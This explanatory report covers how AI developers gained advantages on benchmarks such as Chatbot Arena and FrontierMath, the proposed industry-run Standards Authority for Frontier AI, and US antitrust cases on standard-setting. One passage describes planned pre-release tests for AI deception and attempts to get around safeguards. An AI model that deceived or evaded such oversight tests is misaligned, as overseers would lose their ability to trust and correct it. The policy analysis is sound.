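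Old requests are useful because visitors repeat themselves. In the sample that Singh and colleagues studied, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in whether none, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles. They compared each version with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

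| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly, which suggests that the model learned to suit the Arena rather than improving overall. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because another AI model judged the answers and the researchers trained each version only once. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not what Google or OpenAI did with theirs.

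### The operators' reply

LMArena, the team that runs the site, disputed the findings in April 2025. It said that any developer could submit versions for private testing and that some chose to submit more than others. It published scores only for models that developers released, and saw no point in listing models the public couldn't use. It also objected that the doubling on ArenaHard came from an AI judge, whereas people vote on the site.

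The reply deals well with luck, since a lucky result in private testing soon stops mattering if the published score rests on new votes cast after release. But it doesn't address what developers learn from testing. A company that tries 27 versions finds out which style visitors prefer, and after release it still has that advantage over a company that tried only one. The offer of equal access also helps only developers who know about it, and Singh and colleagues concluded from the pattern of use that many did not.

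A related problem had already emerged that month with Meta's Llama 4. The version that reached second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the model it released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena tightened its own policies. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena welcomed the suggestion to change how it selects models for battles but rejected the proposal to publish every private score.

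The project began at a university, became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations to AI developers, so it now has a commercial reason to keep the largest ones satisfied. Singh and colleagues suspect that the unequal treatment grew out of many small concessions to large developers, but they don't document those negotiations. Their study therefore provides stronger evidence for the advantage itself than for how developers obtained it.

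### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, launched FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark of hundreds of difficult, unpublished problems. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

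OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, and it had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

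Epoch AI then published the terms of ownership and access, and said it was completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and reported a score of about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

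The developer's funding, its privileged access and the late disclosure are therefore established, but no advantage has been measured. The access could still have been valuable, because a developer that can read the questions learns which abilities to work on, even if it never trains on the answers. Its competitors did not have this access.

### Influence on AI policy

Studies of lobbying cover more than testing and rely more on what people report. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about whether industry was capturing regulation in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none. Their answers reflect how informed people saw US policymaking before the incidents and agreements of 2026, and 17 interviews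 can't show how often these tactics worked.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, officials who move into industry jobs, and consortia that set standards without other interested groups. The researchers searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from articles they had collected while discussing the subject. The other 75 came from Reuters, mostly from the months around the international AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France.

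Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and shared none for 35. They resolved the differences by discussion and arrived at 249 instances, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. They found no capture in 11 of the Reuters articles.

The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-collected articles but 3% of those from Reuters, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The list of mechanisms is also broad. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common kind was breaking or misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company can break copyright law without influencing any regulator, though doing so may be serious misconduct.

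Birhane and colleagues' most useful result for standards is a set of capture tactics that other researchers can look for in the history of a particular decision. For example, someone with access to JTC 21's drafts could check which company's wording survived and who had opposed it. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture takes place or whether it changed any rule.

### Authority from designing the test

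A company may not need votes on a committee if officials already accept its tests as the right ones. Abdu and Jacobs object to treating such tests as standards, and argue that designing and promoting them also gives companies authority over policy. People come to see a company that publishes a test for bias as an expert on bias, and to treat how much bias society should accept as an engineering problem.

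Abdu and Jacobs give the example of OpenAI, which describes itself as "leading the way in safety" and refers to its work on child safety, bias and elections. They also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told the US Senate that AI testing was far less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for funding to improve it. They see this as a way to postpone regulation and put industry's technical experts at the centre of it. The testimony may also have been accurate. In 2026, Cotra similarly described the science as immature while arguing for more transparency.

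The essay is conceptual, contains no counts and doesn't trace a particular law to this kind of language. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the essay's description of companies acting as their own judges, but its verdict was unfavourable and led to restrictions, so control over a test doesn't always produce a lenient result.

Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath fit the argument less well because no AI developer designed them. Academics built Chatbot Arena and a research group built FrontierMath, and developers' high scores impressed people partly because the tests seemed independent. Undisclosed funding or special access is therefore more harmful in these tests than in a company's own test, which readers already know to treat with caution.

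Abdu and Jacobs want standards to be agreed before evaluations, with input from experts in the relevant harms and people affected by AI. They recognise that companies have also used formal standards to their own advantage, for instance by supporting complex requirements that are costly for competitors. JTC 21 illustrates this difficulty, since more than half of its known members come from companies and consultancies, even though it has formal votes and public consultation. But its procedure also gave the Commission the power to reject a standard that large companies wanted. No outside authority had that power over Chatbot Arena or FrontierMath.

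## What would an industry-run standards authority for frontier AI control?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would write rules for the companies that build the most capable models and decide which outsiders are qualified to audit them. SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for US brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it, but SAFA would have no equivalent supervisor.

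### From an essay to a plan

In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. On July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis called for a permanent US-led standards body, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, other AI companies and European officials, and he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

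Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

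In mid-September, Amodei urged AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

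That confirmation is the main thing the companies have announced. Most other details, including SAFA's name, come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on September 24. The sources said the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord could give SAFA work, because someone has to decide what a proper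 audit involves.

By early December, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, and one of its founders had begun asking for a law. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Zweifel-Keegan's December 4 column, *A view from DC*, the legislation would make testing mandatory and let the government or a licensed tester block a model. SAFA could not have that power on its own.

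### The powers Hassabis proposed

Hassabis would let the standards body decide which companies it covers. A model would be "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish model cards, defend themselves against hackers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

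The body would also write the test protocols, at first in consultation with the AI labs. It might revise them every quarter and replace benchmarks that had become too easy. Later it would build its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

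At first, labs would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. That is enough time to run prepared tests but short for a deeper investigation, such as METR's assessment inside Anthropic, which took about two and a half months.

Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the protocol had proved itself, even though that decision would turn a voluntary review into one that developers must pass to sell their models.

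The body's most far-reaching power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis gives this half a sentence in his essay and doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or whether the labs would have a vote.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA's reported functions are narrower. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. It would also set the qualifications for people who audit models and labs, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Like Hassabis's standards body, it would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment.

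The power over auditors may be the most important of these, because frontier evaluators have no accreditor and SAFA could become one. Anthropic and OpenAI, which METR assesses, would then help decide whether METR is fit to assess them. An evaluator that had published an awkward finding might worry about its next approval, even if nobody at SAFA mentioned the finding.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add tests beyond CAISI's. The group also has not decided who can join SAFA, and Stan notes that the reports do not describe any enforcement powers.

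The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser include members of both political parties. They include Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Both scientists know the field well, but Barnes would be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. SAFA would need a rule that keeps advisers out of decisions about their own organisations.

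| Power | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported | Does it need government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define frontier models | Yes, by benchmark | Yes, by benchmark | Only to bind companies that don't join |
| Write test protocols | Yes | Standards for outside testing | Only for tests that use classified information |
| Review models before release | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Undecided whether SAFA itself would test | No, if developers agree |
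| Require a pass before US deployment | Yes, later | Not reported | Yes |
| Set rules for reporting incidents | Labs would help fix serious flaws after release | Yes | Only to bind companies that don't join |
| Qualify outside auditors | Would promote auditors, with government | Yes | Only to make the qualification compulsory |
| Coordinate a slowdown | Yes, if necessary | Not reported | Probably, because of competition law |

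The three companies can bind themselves by contract, which could include fines. But a company that never joins has no obligations to SAFA, and a member that dislikes a decision may be able to leave. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

SAFA could still affect companies outside it. If an insurer covers a hospital's AI system only when a SAFA-qualified auditor has examined the model, a developer that wants the hospital's business needs such an auditor, whether or not it has joined SAFA. This would give SAFA much of a regulator's power without a vote by any legislature.

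### How FINRA works

US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers. It sets their exams, writes rules of conduct, inspects firms, and fines, suspends or bars those who break the rules. Firms pay for this through fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading.

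The SEC can overrule FINRA at several points. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment, and most cannot take effect until the SEC approves them. A firm or broker that FINRA penalizes can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

Public governors, who come from outside the industry, outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Small firms elect three governors, large firms three, and mid-sized firms one. Nguyen and colleagues report a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. The value of a public majority therefore depends on the rules for who qualifies as a public member.

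SEC supervision also makes FINRA's powers easier to defend in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that kind of power alone. If Congress made SAFA's tests compulsory but gave no public agency the final decision, a developer that failed them could make the same argument.

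### FINRA's record

FINRA's critics can point to its serious failure in the case of Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion by selling certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had missed chances to investigate, despite credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One obstacle was doubt about whether the certificates were securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them. A SAFA that covers only models above a benchmark score could face similar doubts about its authority over a model just below that score.

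*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that 7% of US financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, could have barred more of them. The study didn't compare them with advisers under a purely government regulator, so it can't show that self-regulation made the problem worse.

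FINRA's defenders can use the same study, because its data came from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public register, where any customer can look up a broker's record. FINRA also bars or suspends several hundred people in a typical year at no direct cost to taxpayers, though those counts are weak evidence of how much misconduct it misses. The SEC, the obvious alternative, has failed too, missing Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud for years despite repeated, detailed warnings.

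The effect on small firms is harder to judge. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it was formed in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Small brokers often blame compliance costs. That is plausible, since many of these costs are fixed, but mergers, cheap online trading and a move towards other kinds of financial advice also reduced the number.

### Where the comparison fails

Almost everything that makes FINRA effective comes from the state. Federal law requires brokers to join and defines much of what counts as an offence, and the SEC can reverse FINRA's decisions. Hassabis's proposal for a "federally overseen" body kept part of this. As reported, SAFA would be funded by the industry and use rules written by it, like FINRA, but would have no federal overseer.

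In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf was attacking Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei had compared to bank supervision. In a newsletter titled *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The criticism applies more strongly to SAFA, which would write the rules as well as check compliance with them. Karpf overstates the case a little, since losing a big customer can also hurt a developer, but customers have little reason to punish a developer for harm to other people.

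A regulator with only three paying members also has to consider how each will react to every hard decision. Suppose SAFA cost $150 million a year and its three founders split the bill equally. If one left in protest at a decision, SAFA would lose a third of its income, and the other two would each have to pay $75 million instead of $50 million to make up the difference. FINRA can lose almost any one of its firms with little effect on its income, and few firms can realistically leave.

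FINRA also does a different job from the one Hassabis has in mind. It mostly polices how firms and brokers behave and doesn't test each share or fund before it goes on sale. Complaints from cheated investors give it evidence after the event. A test that an AI model must pass before deployment is closer to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft, which is the approach Amodei prefers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants a federal agency that could block a release from its first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum, based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. All three men want outside testing but disagree about who should make the final decision.

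### The case for an industry body

Nobody has offered a quick alternative. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete, Duball reports. One new House bill, the RSI Safety Act, would make developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, but a reporting requirement is not a test that a model must pass. The choice for the next year may therefore be between SAFA and each company's own rules.

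Without agreed tests, the government can also act abruptly. Anthropic had no protocol it could have followed to avoid the freeze on its models. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, then restricted GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners and released it publicly only after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. A standards body could at least tell developers in advance what they had to show. This would also help the public, because officials who have to improvise may overreact to one model and overlook the next.

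The companies also have the people and the money. Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to hire first-rate specialists and pay for large-scale tests. CAISI can use classified information that SAFA can't, but it depends on a government budget. SAFA could also move faster than a formal committee.

Speed and expertise are good reasons to let the companies help write the tests, but they don't explain why the companies should also run the body or why it should have no supervisor. Hassabis's original plan had the same expertise and about the same timetable, under government supervision. The real argument for leaving the government out is that the White House declined to take part. If SAFA works well, it could give Congress tested rules to adopt, but it could also give Congress a reason to do nothing. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies'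 existing safety group, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Axios reports that the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. 李 describes a related worry inside the industry, that these developers would have to meet SAFA's standards without helping to write them.

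Hassabis expects labs to help fix serious flaws after release, which is harder for developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can change it overnight, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and users can remove safeguards or watermarks. A test that covered the whole service, including the filters around a model, would favour closed models. That may be fair, because a dangerous model is harder to control once anyone can copy it. But the test would need to measure that extra danger rather than be designed as if every developer runs its models on its own servers.

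Hassabis's main answer is to exempt models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, from the process. He would also give open-source developers seats on the board, and Axios reports that he wants independent members to hold the majority. He says the "Frontier Lab" label would be open to anyone whose model met the benchmarks and would carry "significant prestige".

The exemption helps a small company only while its models stay small, and it is hard to reconcile with the dangers Hassabis describes. Suppose a model counts as frontier if it scores 60% on a test of hacking ability, and the body raises that threshold to 80% a year later because the leading models have improved. A start-up's new model that scores 70% is then exempt, although it is more capable than some models the body tested the year before. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models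 beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt some of those models. A threshold fixed at a level of danger would cover them, but it would also cover more small developers every year.

The prestige could also count against exempt start-ups, whose models would lack the label. Board seats would let open-source developers take part in decisions but not block them. Hassabis doesn't say how many seats they would get or who would choose their representatives, and 李's account of SAFA doesn't mention such seats.

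Where SAFA sets its capability threshold matters a great deal to companies such as Meta. The working group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA could include them later if their models became capable enough. Meta is large and wealthy, and its chief executive had helped to stop the executive order. Three of its competitors would choose the benchmarks that determine when the rules apply to it. They might have good technical reasons for their choices, but if they did not, Meta would have no supervisor to appeal to.

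### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote their article while the White House was still reviewing its own FINRA-style proposal. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a body modelled on FINRA that answers to the SEC could be reasonable, but they list five questions its designers would have to settle.

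The paper begins with independence, because a body that AI companies pay for could lose the public's trust, as the credit-rating agencies did in 2008. It argues that a well-balanced board isn't enough. It calls for funding from outside the industry for defining what counts as safe, and for separate organisations to carry out the tests.

A frontier AI tester might discover a new way to attack a power grid, a kind of national security secret that FINRA's inspections have never produced. Its early access to every leading model would also make it a target for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took too much control of the tester, it could become an arm of theirs without their usual protections. If it avoided dangerous subjects, an adversary might find a weakness first. One proposal is to decide in advance which results go to the public, which go only to the developer and which stay classified.

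The body would also need legitimacy outside the companies and Washington. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Americans may distrust tests that cover cyberattacks but ignore jobs, privacy and inequality. Under the proposal, allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. This would slow agreement, which is a drawback for a body whose main advantage is speed.

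They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models used only internally. They also want stable careers for evaluators and rules on conflicts of interest.

Measurement is the hardest of the five problems to solve through better governance. Benchmarks saturate, evaluators leave out margins of error, and a model can change after its test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, and say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Admitting this is honest, but provisional results are a poor basis for Hassabis's plan to make a pass compulsory soon after the voluntary stage. A company barred from selling a model could fairly ask why a provisional result was enough to block it, and a company that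 passed could advertise the result as final.

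## What does competition law allow rivals who set standards together?

A developer that lost business because of SAFA's tests would have no federal supervisor to appeal to, but it could sue. SAFA's founders compete with one another, and US competition (antitrust) law limits what competitors may agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company injured by such an agreement can recover three times its loss (treble damages).

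Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendant can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved that benefit with less harm.

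Agreements on standards usually fall under the rule of reason because they can help or harm competition. A shared test helps buyers, and a newcomer that passes it gains credibility that would otherwise take years to earn. But competitors who agree on what counts as acceptable also agree, in effect, not to make or buy anything else. They can use the standard to shut out a rival's design or to stop competing on quality.

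### Hydrolevel and the answer to a letter

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, therefore required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops to a set level. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. One company, McDonnell & Miller, had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a competitor called Hydrolevel brought out a version with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

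The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what McDonnell & Miller did next. One of its vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a "no". Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, so Hardin answered a question he had helped write. He called his answer "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking and mailed it on ASME letterhead.

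The answer warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. An appeals court later found this reasoning flawed, because a device placed high enough in the boiler stops the fuel in time despite the delay. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen had already told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. James had become chairman of the subcommittee by the time it considered the complaint. ASME replied in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper report in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. His role became public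 only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

Six of the nine justices upheld the verdict against ASME. Five of them held that a standards body is liable for what its volunteers do with its apparent authority, even if it neither approved their actions nor gained from them. Customers had believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and only ASME could introduce safeguards against a repeat. The majority reasoned that a standards body liable only for what it had approved would have reason to know as little as possible about its volunteers. ASME's nonprofit status was no defence. After a retrial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million.

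Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to crippling damages. Such liability is a serious worry for any small nonprofit that writes standards. The majority eased that worry a little by noting that the case did not involve an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by safety considerations.

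AI test criteria will need much more interpretation than a rule about water levels. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber model, for example, depends on the words "many" and "hardened". Suppose a standard required developers to be able to "withdraw" a dangerous model, and a start-up that releases open weights asked what that meant. If a volunteer from a closed-model company answered that a developer must be able to recall every copy, the start-up would fail, although nobody had voted to exclude open models. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends letting people with a commercial interest take part if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. At ASME, however, a single interested volunteer could answer for the whole committee.

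### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

In the second case, the companies openly outvoted their rival. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the most influential electrical code in the United States. Many state and local governments adopt it with little or no change, and many insurers won't cover a building that departs from it. In 1980 the code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, known as conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to allow plastic as well. Its product was easier to bend and cheaper to install, but there was some scientific evidence that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

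An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, signed up 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and their organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

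The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head sued Allied Tube. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rule and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. But it also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which would triple to $11.4 million under antitrust law.

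Allied's defence was that it had been lobbying. Under a line of cases that began with *Noerr* in 1961, companies do not break antitrust law by jointly pressing the government for a law that hurts their competitors. Allied argued that because so many governments copied the electrical code, influencing the code was the most effective way to influence legislation.

The Supreme Court rejected Allied's claim to immunity by seven votes to two. No government had given the association official authority, and some of the people who made its decisions stood to profit from excluding a competitor. Allied had also organised the vote that made the decision, which went beyond trying to persuade an independent body. Following the association's rules did not excuse Allied, because those rules might not protect enough against biased members. The court ruled only on immunity and did not give general rules on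 when standard-setting breaks the law. Justice White, in dissent, thought the ruling would expose people who help write safety codes to lawsuits whenever their efforts affected competition.

Companies may still lobby governments directly and argue their case before a standards body with accurate evidence. They face less risk if a government adopts the standard. Indian Head recovered damages only for the code's own effect on the market, such as the stigma of being left out, and not for losses from laws that copied it. A start-up might therefore have a claim if it lost hospital customers because insurers relied on SAFA's tests, but probably not if it lost them because Congress had made the same tests compulsory. Amodei's campaign for federal legislation is ordinary lobbying, which antitrust law permits.

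Three companies that started with all the votes in a standards body would not need to pack a vote, which takes effort in an association with thousands of members. Allied's lawyer conceded that *Noerr* would not have protected the steel companies if the association's rules had given them a veto over changes to the code. The jury's finding of partial sincerity also matters for AI, where a developer may truly believe that a competitor's open model is dangerous. That belief may well be correct, and plastic conduit did raise a real safety question, but even a correct belief gives the developer no right to control the vote. The association later approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987.

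### When competitors enforce a standard together

The court also noted that joint efforts to enforce a standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on what the standard should be. It cited *Radiant Burners* (1961), in which a manufacturer said a gas industry association had refused to give its gas burner a seal of approval after tests that were not objective and were influenced by competing manufacturers. Gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner, so customers could not use it. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed.

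AI has similar bottlenecks. Developers need computing power and app stores, and Google supplies both. If the members of a standards body published a test and let customers decide how to use the results, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the members agreed that Google's cloud business would not host any model that hadn't passed, the agreement would look much more like a boycott.

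### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which amended an older law on research ventures, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. The 2004 Act covers writing, revising and interpreting a voluntary standard, as well as using it to assess products, which includes the kind of letter Hardin wrote.

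A standards body gets two protections automatically, according to the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Courts must judge its work under the rule of reason, never as illegal per se. It can also recover its legal costs from a plaintiff whose claim was frivolous or in bad faith. A third protection limits a successful plaintiff to recovering its actual loss, instead of three times that amount. To get this protection, the body must notify the FTC and the Justice Department within 90 days of starting work on a standard, and update the notice if its activities change significantly, according to the law firm Venable (2004).

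Despite these protections, a standards body that helps one member exclude another can lose in court and owe actual damages. The Act doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the standard doesn't reasonably require, or agreements to fix prices or divide a market.

The companies that take part get even less protection. Congress defined a standards body to exclude its participants, and it kept full liability for those whose business stands to benefit directly from the standard. If the facts of *Allied Tube* happened today and a court also held the association liable, the association could limit its share to the actual loss by filing a notice in time, but Allied would still owe three times that amount. This puts the heavier penalty on the company with the motive to cheat, but it also gives a developer little legal protection for joining a properly run standards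 body.

SAFA probably would not qualify, because the Act applies only to bodies whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus. SAFA's founders had not decided who could join. SAFA could qualify if they opened the membership and gave other groups real influence, so the Act gives them some incentive to do so.

Part of the older law might suit the three companies better. It protects joint research ventures, which can include running experiments, developing test techniques and exchanging research results. This protection extends to the companies themselves, so if they file a notice naming every member, they too owe only actual damages. The companies could therefore develop a better test for cyberattack together without new legislation from Congress.

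### Agreeing on tests and agreeing to slow down

An agreement on tests lets each company release a model as soon as it passes. If a model fails and its developer fixes it in a week, the developer can release it then. Under an agreement to pause development for six months, that developer would have to wait out the pause, however safe its model was. Customers would lose the improvements that competition would have brought in the meantime, which is the kind of harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

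The research-venture law makes nearly the same distinction. It does not cover agreements that restrict what members may sell, or agreements that limit their other research unless the limit is needed to protect the venture's secrets. A promise not to train a larger model would fall outside it. That wouldn't make the promise illegal, but the companies would have to defend it without this law's protection.

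| What competitors agree to do | Likely treatment by US courts | Protection under the amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Study test methods together | Rule of reason | Yes, including the member companies if they file a notice |
| Publish voluntary test criteria | Rule of reason | For a qualifying standards body, but not its participants |
| Refuse to deal with developers that fail | Stricter scrutiny | Doubtful |
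| Delay releases or limit research | Unsettled, and possibly illegal per se | None |
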